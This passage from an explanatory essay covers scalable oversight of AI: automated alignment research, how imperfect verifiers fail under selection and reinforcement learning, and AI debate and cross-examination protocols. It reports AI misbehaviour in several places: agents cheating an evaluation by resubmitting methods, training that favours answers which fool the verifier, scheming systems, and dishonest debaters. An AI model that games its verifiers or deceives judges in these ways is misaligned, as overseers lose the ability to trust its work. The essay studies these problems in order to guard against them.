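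This is a good reason to think researchers can recognise some good ideas, but much weaker evidence that they can reject bad ones, because ideas can also spread when people are too easily convinced. A human author is usually trying to be right, so most of her mistakes are honest, and colleagues can ask how she reached her conclusion. Reviewers used to such authors may do worse against a system that training has made persuasive. Rejecting bad proposals also matters more here, since accepting a single one could be disastrous.

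How well Leike's claim holds up probably depends on the verification budget. A bad proposal that looks good in a ten-minute review may be easier to write than a good one. It is harder to fool an expert who studies the proposal for a month while well-informed critics look for flaws in it.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the plan to automate alignment research could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Their argument concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is estimating the probability that a new AI system is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. Researchers can't safely find out by giving the system an opportunity to cause serious harm, so they have to use indirect evidence, such as tests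 of honesty, and decide how much it proves.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in AI-written research may be harder to spot than human errors. Training on human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss. AI mistakes may also differ from the ones reviewers are used to. For instance, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal to a system that it is being tested.

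Even correct papers can together support a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a system is safe, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, and it has a one-in-ten chance of being false, that probability may be about one in ten. A reviewer who checks the papers separately may miss the shared assumption.

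In other sciences, later work often exposes such errors. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. In alignment, a mistaken assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error.

Even if alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce, the evaluation has to be reliable the first time. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human alignment researchers also lack safe feedback, so their case against automation depends on AI errors being harder to spot than human ones. They give plausible reasons to expect this but do not measure the difference.

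### Alignment failures that people can measure

Work on some alignment problems takes much less effort to check. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), by a group that included Anthropic researchers, describes AI agents that tried to correct ten known failures. These included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that wrote the two rejected papers.

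Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, describe it in writing before seeing any results, and use it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator then tested the model on three to five benchmarks and calculated how much of the possible improvement it had achieved on each:

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The result is 0 if the model has not improved and 1 if it is perfect. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these results, which is 0 if any of them is 0, so an agent could not succeed by neglecting a benchmark. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0. The evaluator also disqualified methods that significantly harmed the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

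For each failure, the researchers kept another benchmark hidden from the agents. The top-ranked method improved on the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. Because the researchers also used these benchmarks to choose which leading methods to study further, they needed a test that had played no part in the selection. They had an AI auditor hold simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, and the chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every case. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

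Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the failures. On all seven, the best agent method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so it is too optimistic for the same reason as the job-training result. The hidden benchmarks and the audits are better evidence that the methods work.

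In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of a slightly stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best solution scored 65% in the audits, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training.

Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a higher score. None of the methods the study reports came from these attempts, but the researchers warn that an agent that tried harder to cheat could manipulate the evaluation.

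The results fit Wei's law about easily verified tasks, and the checks took little effort because people had already built and validated the benchmarks. The results leave Leike's claim about evaluating research largely untested, since automated tests scored the methods and nobody had to decide whether an argument was sound. But they suggest that people can avoid some of the hardest evaluation. If people can agree on how to measure a failure, they can let agents search for a remedy and spend their time checking whether the measurement is right.

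Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Agents also have no benchmark when a failure is new, or so rare that nobody has measured it. The researchers suggest training a model to predict such failures from those of earlier AI systems. Developers could estimate the model's accuracy from past systems, but they could not confirm a prediction about the next system until that system existed.

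## What a verifier's mistakes cost under selection and training

Reviewers, model judges and even carefully validated benchmarks make some mistakes. How much harm those mistakes do depends partly on how much of the work being checked is good.

Suppose an AI proposes 10,000 solutions to open problems, and 1% of them are correct. The verifier passes 95% of the correct solutions and 5% of the wrong ones. Then 95 correct solutions and 495 wrong ones pass, so only 16% of what passes is correct. If half of the solutions had been correct, 95% of what passed would have been correct.

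In general, the correct share of what passes is

(a × m) / (a × m + f × w)

where m and w are the shares of candidates that are correct and wrong, a is the chance that a correct one passes, and f is the false acceptance rate. For 90% of the accepted solutions to be correct in this example, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.11%.

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, apply this relation to AI systems that generate candidates, keep the ones that pass and retrain on them. They count in m only correct candidates the system has not already found. As the system uses up the easy discoveries, m shrinks, and unless f shrinks too, errors make up a growing share of the newly accepted items. If m falls from 1% to 0.1% while 99% of candidates are still wrong, only 1.9% of the newly accepted items are discoveries. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. It hardly affects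 formal proofs, where f is close to zero, but a laboratory test or a model judge that was good enough at the start of a project may be nearly useless by the end.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

Overseers often use a verifier to choose among answers instead of passing or failing each one. In *best-of-N* selection, a model produces N answers, the verifier scores them all, and the overseer uses the highest-scoring one. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) work out how much is lost when the verifier is imperfect.

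Let G be the true quality of an answer and P its score, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Assume they are jointly normal with correlation r.

1. Write G = rP + √(1 − r²) × Z. Here Z is the part of quality that has nothing to do with the score, and it averages zero.
2. The verifier picks the answer with the highest P. This choice depends only on the scores, so Z still averages zero for the winner.
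3. The winner's expected quality is therefore r times the expected highest score among N answers.
4. A perfect verifier has r = 1, so an imperfect one achieves r times the perfect verifier's gain.

For example, suppose a model writes 100 essays whose true marks average 60, with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of 100 normal draws is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so a perfect marker would pick an essay with a true mark of about 85. A marker whose scores correlate with the true marks at r = 0.5 would pick one with a true mark of about 72.5.

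Writing more essays does little to make up the difference, because the highest score rises very slowly with N. The poor marker would need about two million essays to find one worth 85. For very large N, the number needed approaches N^(1/r²), which would be 100 million here, but Reddy M and Karmakar warn that this formula greatly overstates the number at practical sizes. Improving the marker is often more effective. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.65 helps about as much as increasing the number of essays from 100 to 1,000.

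### When more candidates make the choice worse

In this model, adding candidates improves the expected quality of the answer picked, even with a poor verifier, although a poor verifier loses much of the benefit. This result depends on the normal distribution, which rules out a small group of bad answers that all score extremely well.

Suppose one essay in a thousand is worthless but contains an invented quotation that impresses the marker so much that the essay always gets the top score. The chance that such an essay wins is 1% among ten essays, 63% among 1,000, and over 99% among 5,000. The marker's scores might still correlate well with quality overall, since such essays are rare.

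Reddy M and Karmakar showed a similar effect with small programs built from six arithmetic operations, such as "add 1" and "square". They measured a program's true quality by how many correct outputs it gave on eight inputs. Their imperfect verifier was a simple statistical model that predicted quality without running the program, from how often each operation and each pair of operations appeared. With a single candidate, the average quality was 0.079 out of 1. With 2,048 candidates, running the programs and choosing the best raised it to 0.831. The quality of the statistical model's picks peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.104, although the scores it gave them kept rising.

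In a larger set of programs, the quality of an imperfect verifier's picks levelled off instead of falling. The verifier's scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with true quality, but with 4,096 candidates its picks were worth only 32% as much as a perfect verifier's. Language models judging code did much better than their correlations suggested. In one case the correlation was only about 0.12, but with 32 candidates the picks were worth 74% as much as a perfect verifier's. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to the judges ranking the top candidates well. A verifier's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its performance under selection, which depends on whether it ranks the best candidates correctly.

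For the same reason, correcting a verifier's scores so that they are right on average may not help. Lowering every score by ten points, for example, leaves the same answer with the highest score.

This can happen even when the prover is honest. In Reddy M and Karmakar's experiments, a language model failed to persuade a judge to give higher scores. But selecting the honest attempts that the judge scored highest produced answers whose scores exceeded their true quality by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. A prover with information about the judge's weaknesses would not need many attempts to get an inflated score.

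### The generation-verification gap

Many methods for improving AI systems depend on a model's ability to recognise right answers more reliably than it produces them. Researchers call this difference the *generation-verification gap*, but their ways of measuring it can give opposite results.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as the share of questions for which at least one of K attempts is correct, minus the share for which the verifier picks a correct one. A perfect verifier has a gap of zero. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much a model's accuracy improves when it filters its answers using its own checks, so a larger gap is better.

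Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to close their gap with Weaver, a system that combines many unreliable verifiers. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from 2024, gave 100 answers to each question in four standard sets covering mathematics, science and other academic subjects. Weaver then scored the answers with 33 openly available models. Some were reward models, which developers train to predict how good an answer is, and others were ordinary language models acting as judges.

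| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy | Gap to a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 23.5 points |
| Simple average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% | 22.8 points |
| Most common answer | 72.2% | 19.7 points |
| Single top-ranked reward model | 72.7% | 19.2 points |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 4.2 points |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% | 0 |

Simple averaging worked badly because the verifiers varied so much in quality. Weaver gives more weight to the accurate ones, and it can estimate their accuracy from how often they agree, with almost no labeled answers.

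For instance, suppose three verifiers judge the same answers and make independent mistakes, each equally likely to err on right and wrong answers. The first two agree 74% of the time, the first and third 58%, and the second and third 56%. If all three are better than guessing, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 60%. (The first two are both right 72% of the time and both wrong 2%, which adds up to 74%.) Weaver solves a more general version of this problem. It uses a labelled sample of 1% of the questions to estimate how common correct answers are, and it drops the least informative verifiers.

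The method depends on the verifiers making independent mistakes, because two that make the same mistakes will often agree and look more accurate than they are. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each extra verifier helped less than the last, partly because the models had similar biases on hard questions. Weaver also did poorly on a set of competition problems where very few attempts were correct, as we would expect from the base-rate example. The tests did not include a prover trying to get past all 33 verifiers.

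Running that many verifiers takes a lot of compute, about 35 exaFLOPs to score 100 answers (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained one small model to imitate the combined verdicts. It kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy and used about 1 exaFLOP. They report a 99.97% reduction in compute, but their figures imply about 97%.

Combining verifiers may be necessary because a model cannot always improve by checking its own work. Song and colleagues found that the smallest models gained nothing from self-checking on mathematics problems, even though some of their answers were correct. Larger models did gain, but when they trained repeatedly on the answers they had approved, the gains fell to zero within a few rounds and the answers became less varied. When one model checked another's answers, the gains were larger with stronger verifiers and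 smaller with stronger generators. The models tested are now old, so the pattern is more useful than the numbers.

In newer work on factual questions, *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. They then tested whether each model could state the facts and whether it could tell true versions from false ones. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them. After further training on unrelated facts, they largely lost the ability to state the invented ones but could still recognise many of them.

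This gap is useful to an overseer, since a model may be able to check a claim that it could not have produced. But Davidson and colleagues also found a serious weakness in models trained on a changed version of a fact. The models gave the new answer to an open question, but when asked to check answers, they often accepted the old one as well as the new one. Such a model would be a poor verifier of a report that relied on out-of-date information. The training had not included any statement that the old answer was now wrong, and real news often leaves this out too.

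Tests on leading models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, suggest that the gap between recognising an answer and stating it depends on how much has been written about the subject. Davidson and colleagues asked the models about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For the most obscure facts, the models could neither state nor recognise the answer. With more coverage they could recognise it but not state it, and with enough coverage they could do both. A model's checks therefore add the most on subjects it has read something about but doesn't know well.

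### Training on wrong answers that pass

Reinforcement learning applies selection over and over, since each round of training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more common.

Purely random mistakes slow this down but do not send it in the wrong direction. If a correct answer passes with probability a and every wrong answer with probability f, a strategy that is correct with probability p earns an average reward of

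f + (a − f) × p

If a verifier accepts correct answers at rate a and wrong answers at a lower rate f, a more accurate strategy has a higher average reward. With a = 95% and f = 5%, ten extra percentage points of accuracy raise the average reward by nine points. With a = 70% and f = 30%, they raise it by only four. The smaller difference is harder to detect, so training needs more attempts.

Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because training can make the answers that cause them more common. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct, 89% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% are wrong in a way that always fools the verifier. The verifier passes 95% of the correct answers and none of the ordinary wrong ones. After each round of training, the model produces each kind of answer in the same proportion as among the answers that passed.

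| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Answers that fool the verifier | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 45 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 90 | 9% | 91% | 100% |

After one round, the training looks very successful. But the verifier still rejects one correct answer in twenty and accepts every wrong answer that fools it, so these misleading answers slowly replace the correct ones. The false acceptance rate rises from 1.1% to 100%, although the verifier has not changed, because the only wrong answers left are those it cannot detect. If the verifier had accepted every correct answer, the misleading ones would have stayed at about 9% of all answers.

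The example is tidier than real training, but it shows why no single error rate is safe. A verifier that errs at random 30% of the time might support useful training, while one that accepts only 1% of bad outputs might eventually ruin it. An overseer who measures the false acceptance rate before training can't rely on that figure once training starts.

Avestimehr and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified model of retraining. If a system keeps favouring answers it has already accepted, their advantage over undiscovered ones grows exponentially, and some correct answers may never appear. A wrong answer accepted early can gain the same advantage. Penalising the system for moving too far from a fixed starting point limits the effect, but it doesn't remove wrong answers the system has already accepted.

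Reddy M and Karmakar also tested training directly, using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, with a learned reward model that they kept fixed. The reward model's scores rose while the true reward, measured by running the code, fell by 90%. They then repeated the training but updated the reward model with true execution results from a 10% stream of checks. This kept the true reward six times as high as in the run with the fixed model. It also worked better than using an equal budget for updates from a language-model judge. Their planned alarm for drift in the reward model failed its first test.

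They describe their experiments as a proof of concept, so the exact figures may not carry over to large models. But the pattern matches the coding runs mentioned earlier, where models learned to pass the visible tests and little else. It also suggests that an overseer who can make only a few reliable checks should spread them across training instead of using them all beforehand to build a verifier.

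### Cheap labels, expert labels and where to spend them

In Mallen and Belrose's experiments, where an expert label cost one dollar and a label from a small model cost ten cents, accuracy improved slowly with spending. The table gives the best results of their basic method, which trains on the cheap labels first and then on the expert ones. For comparison, guessing would be right half the time.

| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
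|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Each row costs about four times as much as the one above it, and the improvement shrinks from ten points to five. The last column can be misleading because it counts labels, not money. Cheap labels took up about half of the $257 budget but only about 4% of the $1,025 budget, where nearly all the money went to experts.

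Mallen and Belrose also found improvements that needed no extra labels. Including two worked examples in each question raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at the $65 budget. Asking experts about the cases where the model was least certain raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at the $257 budget, a gain within the margin of error. It made no difference at the two larger budgets.

To improve a verifier that will select from many candidates, the most useful cases to label may be the ones it scores highest. In experiments with small programs, Reddy M and Karmakar found that this took about a tenth as many labels as choosing cases at random, and that it clearly beat labelling the uncertain ones. This makes sense because a verifier's mistake affects the result only if it involves an answer that could be selected.

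An overseer can also save effort by checking work before it is finished. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example where a model has to write D zeros in a row but chooses 0 or 1 at random each time. The model needs on average 2^D × D steps if the verifier checks only finished strings, but 2D if it checks every digit. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million steps compared with 40.

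However, the verifier must be able to tell whether an unfinished piece of work can still be completed correctly. This is easy for a row of zeros, but for a research project it may be harder than judging the finished result. Botta and colleagues assume a perfect verifier in this example.

### Asking specialists what they can rule out

Some questions cross several fields, and no available expert can answer them alone. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) ask each specialist only whether the answer lies in their own field. For example, a cardiologist who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient may still be sure that it isn't heart disease.

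Suppose an AI answers multiple-choice questions about diagnoses, with K options from K different fields. For each question, the overseer picks one of the K specialists at random. If the specialist says yes, the overseer has the correct answer. If the specialist says no, one option is ruled out. The overseer then works out the AI's accuracy A from the questions with a ruled-out option:

1. When the AI is right, it never picks the option that the specialist ruled out.
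2. When the AI is wrong, it picks that option with probability 1/(K − 1), since the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones.
3. If q is the share of questions where the AI avoids the ruled-out option, then 1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1).
4. Rearranging gives A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

If an AI answers four-option questions and avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time, we can estimate its accuracy as 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70% without knowing the correct answer to any question.

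These labels contain less information than full answers. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of one full label takes 1 + (K − 2)/A of them. For an AI with accuracy A = 70%, that is about 3.9 labels with K = 4 options and 12.4 with K = 10. With four options, the method therefore saves money if ruling out one option costs less than about a quarter as much as finding the full answer. If nobody can find the full answer, it may be the only method available.

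The formula also magnifies errors. With ten options, a mistake of one percentage point in q changes the estimated accuracy by nine points, so the specialists must be very reliable within their own fields. The list of options must also include the right answer. Even then, the overseer learns only the AI's overall accuracy, not whether to trust its diagnosis of a particular patient. Yin and colleagues report that the estimate can still guide training by helping an automated search choose between designs for an AI agent.

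### How many discoveries a budget can buy

If producing candidates costs almost nothing and checking them is expensive, the number of discoveries depends mainly on the budget for checking. Avestimehr and colleagues give this approximation for the number of new discoveries in one round:

(B/t) × a × m

B is the budget and one check uses t of it, so the overseer can check B/t candidates. As before, a is the chance that a correct candidate passes, and m is the share of candidates that are both correct and new. The formula is an estimate for cases where the same discovery rarely appears twice in a round, so it isn't a strict upper limit.

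With 1,000 reviewer hours, half an hour per check, and the rates from the first example, the overseer can check 2,000 candidates and expect to accept 19 discoveries. That number would double if the model's candidates were correct twice as often, but it would not change if the model produced candidates ten times faster, because the overseer could still check only 2,000 of them.

The overseer will also accept about 99 wrong candidates. She could reduce that number by spending an hour on each check, which might halve the false acceptance rate, or by keeping the half-hour checks and having a second reviewer check everything that passes.

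| Use of 1,000 hours | Candidates checked | Discoveries accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour each | 2,000 | 19 | 99 | 16% |
| An hour each, with half the false acceptance rate | 1,000 | 9.5 | 25 | 28% |
| Half an hour each, then a second half-hour check of those that pass | 1,889 | 17 | 5 | 78% |

The second review adds little work because only about 6% of candidates reach it, and the overseer loses just two discoveries to it. Avestimehr and colleagues caution that there is no universal rule for dividing a budget when only some candidates get a full check, because the best split depends on how well the first stage sorts them. The figures in this table depend on the two reviewers making independent mistakes. If the second reviewer makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, more than 90 wrong candidates will get through instead of five.

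## How a judge can check a long computation by reading little of it

A second reviewer adds little if she makes the same mistakes as the first. One remedy is debate, in which each of two AI systems has a reason to look for the other's mistakes because it can win by exposing them to the judge. Under strong assumptions, the judge can provably settle a dispute about a million-step computation by reading 23 bits of it (a bit is a single 0 or 1). The proof is short, and most of the difficulty is in meeting the assumptions, especially when the judge is a person.

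### Interactive proofs

Debate builds on interactive proofs. In a standard illustration, the verifier cannot tell red from green, and the prover claims that two balls differ in colour. The verifier puts the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover always knows. If the balls are identical, the prover has to guess and is right half the time, so the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers in a row are therefore good evidence that the colours differ, even though the verifier cannot see the difference.

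This idea lets a verifier with modest computing time check any claim in *PSPACE*, the class of questions that a computer can settle with a modest amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomically long time. By a related result, the PCP theorem, a prover can write the witness for any question in NP in a redundant form. A verifier then has a fair chance of detecting a false claim by reading three randomly chosen bits.

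*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains why overseers can't simply adopt these methods, which apply to tasks with exact mathematical definitions. Whether a legal contract is good depends on what people would think of it, and nobody can write that down as a formula. The verifier can only ask people and receive answers, and the main theorems about interactive proofs are false for computations that consult a "black box" of this kind. The paper avoids this problem by making two provers compete, though others have since proposed protocols with only one.

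### Debate between two provers

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game, in which two debaters see a question and state their answers. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then a human judge decides which debater gave the most true, useful information. Training rewards each debater only for winning.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, answering a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of argument, in which each debater has picked the strongest reply available, rather than a full comparison of the two places. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii,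 she would have lost for conceding that Alaska was not the best answer.

Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations, but a novice can learn something about it by watching two strong players finish one game and counting the score. Debate can work this way only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they present as a claim that people would have to test for each kind of question.

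They also proved a theorem about an idealised debate, in which the judge is an ordinary algorithm with limited time and the debaters play perfectly. If the number of statements can grow with the size of the question, debate can settle any question in PSPACE. An interactive proof with a single prover can settle the same class of questions, so debate doesn't extend the range of formal questions a judge can check. Its advantages are that the judge's part is much simpler and that the method can be adapted to questions that depend on human judgement.

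Suppose a computation counts the primes below 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says there are seven.

1. Alice has to divide her count between the two halves of the range. She says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the three.
2. She divides the three into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the two.
3. She divides the two into one from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob challenges the latter.
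4. She says that 14 is not prime but 15 is. Bob challenges 15.
5. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses.

Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her counts have to add up, so at every stage her count for at least one part must be wrong. Narrowing sixteen numbers down to one takes four halvings, and narrowing a billion takes about 30. The judge only has to add pairs of counts and test whether one number is prime at the end.

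Bob has a harder job, since he must know at each stage which half contains the error. Finding it in a very large range may take an enormous amount of computation. The 2018 theorem allows for this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Cross-examination

In the debate about primes, Alice reveals her reasoning one challenge at a time. In *cross-examination*, she writes out the whole computation first. Bob then points to one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to work out how much a judge has to read. It defines a problem's *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to reach the right verdict every time.

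The computation is described as a circuit of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate gives 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one of them is. Everyone knows the circuit and can look up its inputs. Alice argues that the final output is 0, and Bob argues that it is 1.

1. Alice writes down a value for every gate.
2. Bob names one gate.
3. The judge reads the number of that gate, the value Alice gave it and the values of its two inputs.
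4. Bob wins if Alice's value does not follow from those inputs. He also wins if he named the final gate and Alice wrote 1 for it. Otherwise, Alice wins.

Here is a circuit with three gates and the inputs 1, 1, 0 and 1:

| Gate | Rule | True value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first input AND second input | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | third input AND fourth input | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (final) | gate 1 OR gate 2 | 1 | 0 |

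Alice's value for gate 3 is consistent with her values for gates 1 and 2, so a judge who checked only gate 3 would find no error. Bob names gate 1. The judge sees that both inputs are 1 and that Alice wrote 0, so Bob wins.

The same reasoning covers a circuit of any size. If the true output is 0, Alice can write the true value of every gate. Bob then has no winning move, because each value follows from its inputs and the final value is 0.

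Now suppose the true output is 1. If Alice writes 1 for the final gate, Bob names that gate and wins. If she writes 0, at least one of her values does not follow from its gate's inputs. If they all did, then working forwards from the real inputs, every gate would have its true value, and the final value would be 1. Bob wins by naming a gate whose value does not follow.

Naming one gate out of S takes log₂(S) bits. The judge reads those, plus one bit for the gate's value and two for its inputs, which gives

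log₂(S) + 3 bits

A circuit with 2^20 gates (1,048,576) therefore needs 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Doubling the circuit adds one bit, so a circuit with a trillion gates (about 2^40) needs 43 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol in which Alice does not write out the whole computation. The debaters start at the final gate and take turns choosing which input to follow back, until they reach one of the original inputs. The judge reads one bit for each level of the circuit and one for the input. A million gates arranged as a balanced tree have 20 levels, so the judge reads 21 bits. If the same gates formed a single chain, the judge would read about a million bits, and cross-examination would require far fewer.

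### The theorem about PSPACE/poly

Cross-examination also works on the judge's own reasoning. Suppose the judge would normally read all of a long debate transcript and apply some rules to reach a verdict. Alice can write out that process too, and Bob can point to a mistake in it. The judge then checks one step instead of carrying out the whole process.

This leads to the 2026 paper's main theorem. For inputs of n bits, the problems that a judge can decide with O(log n) queries are exactly those in *PSPACE/poly*. O(log n) means at most some fixed multiple of log n once n is large. The "/poly" means that a procedure for solving the problem may also use a table prepared in advance for each input length, provided the table is not too long.

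The proof has two halves. By the 2018 result, every problem in PSPACE has a debate in which the judge's work takes at most n^a steps, for some fixed a. With cross-examination, the judge can check that work by reading about a × log₂(n) + 3 bits, which is O(log n) with or without the prepared table. For the second half, suppose the judge reads only a × log₂(n) bits. Even if each choice of what to read depends on the previous answers, the judge can reach only about n^a different positions. The debaters can drop the rounds that the judge could never look at, and a table of manageable length can describe everything the judge might do. The result is an ordinary debate, so the problem is in PSPACE/poly.

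The same count shows why the judge cannot read much less. If the answer depends on all n input bits, the judge must be able to reach any of them, which takes at least log₂(n) queries. Choosing at random what to read hardly helps, because a judge who does so and may be wrong up to a third of the time still needs at least log₂(n) − 3 queries.

An input of a million bits takes roughly 20 queries at minimum, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues are too optimistic when they conclude that around 20 are enough however complex the problem is. Under their proof, the judge reads 43 bits if its work takes n² steps and 63 if it takes n³. Both numbers are still tiny, so the point about slow growth holds. It would also be hard to show that ordinary problems need many more queries than the minimum. Proving that some problem in NP needs log₂(n) + 6 queries would show that it needs a circuit of at least 8n gates,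 and the best such result so far is about 5n.

The theorem assumes that the debaters are all-powerful, so an honest Bob always finds the mistake. It also assumes that everyone agrees on a formal procedure in advance. The engineer with the password change could use the theorem if she and the two debaters agreed on which computation would show that the old phone has lost access. Wentworth could not use it to choose his fridge because he has no such procedure.

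Finally, the judge must read without error. A judge who misread each bit with a probability of 1% would read all 23 correctly only 79% of the time. If the errors are independent, reading each bit three times and taking the majority raises this to about 99%. A judge who reliably misunderstands a certain kind of step is a bigger problem, because rereading doesn't help and a dishonest debater could steer the dispute towards such steps.

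A bit is also a poor measure of human effort. A person can check in a moment that 1 AND 1 is not 0, but a lawyer might need an hour to check a step such as "this clause is enforceable". Brown-Cohen and colleagues list several of these issues as open problems, including whether debates between real language models would show the slow growth the theory predicts.

### When the debaters have limits too

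If an honest debater needs unlimited computing power, the guarantee may be useless in practice, because an honest model might be able to win only by searching through every possible solution, which no real model could do. The 2023 paper on *doubly-efficient debate* removes this requirement. An honest debater needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem without a judge would take, and still has the advantage over a dishonest debater with unlimited power. The method is called doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge can work efficiently.

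The paper also allows steps that depend on human judgement. The debaters use what they learned in training to predict what people would say, and only the judge asks actual people. Suppose for now that people always give the same answer to the same question. Alice writes out her assessment of a contract clause by clause, Bob names one clause where he thinks she is wrong, and the judge asks a person about that clause. The judge needs to ask only one question, however many clauses the contract has.

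These queries are for training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that once the models are in use, the debate should still run, but without human judges. The overseer would trust Alice's answer unless Bob objected.

The guarantee covers only work that people could have checked by going through every step. It doesn't cover obfuscated arguments, where a dishonest debater can quickly produce a flawed argument that an honest debater would take far too long to refute.

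### What K measures

People disagree, and the same person may answer differently on another day. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have a second protocol for noisy judgements. In their example, a researcher asks an AI to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn and to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw.

For each study, Alice states what share of people would say it has such a flaw, perhaps 75%. If Bob does not object, a random draw labels the study "flawed" with a 75% chance. Each debater supplies a random number for the draw, so neither can control the result alone. If Bob objects, the debate stops and the judge asks many people. Alice wins if the share who say "flawed" is close enough to 75%. Otherwise, Bob wins.

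Small errors can accumulate. If Alice skews every estimate slightly, the final answer can change without any single step looking wrong. The protocol therefore depends on a number K, called a *Lipschitz constant*. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K × δ.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in the conference version of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, explain this by comparing two ways to summarise a population's answers to a yes-or-no question. The average is robust, because small errors in individual answers change it only slightly, but whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even is extremely fragile. If 1,000 people would all say no, the number of yeses is certain to be even, but if each has a 0.1% chance of saying yes by mistake, it will be odd 43% of the time. K is about 1,000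 in that case.

A contract can be just as fragile. If it is acceptable only when all 1,000 of its clauses are, and people always accept a good clause, K is again about 1,000. With a 0.1% chance of wrongly rejecting each clause, reviewers would reject a perfect contract 63% of the time. A better procedure would take a majority vote on each clause. If 90% of people judge each clause correctly, a majority of 51 opinions brings K below 5. The extra opinions add little human work because the debaters predict them, and the judge still asks real people only about the step in dispute.

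### Twenty million opinions

The number of human-judgement queries does not depend on the length of the work, so for any fixed K it is constant. But the constant is very large. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate the protocol with these values, which match those in the 2023 original:

d = 150K, rounded up
r = 192 × d² × log 100

Here r is the number of answers that the judge collects after an objection. The logarithm is the natural one, about 4.605. The proof uses it to keep the chance of a serious sampling error at or below 2e^(−r/(192d²)), which works out at 2/100. For K = 1, d is 150 and

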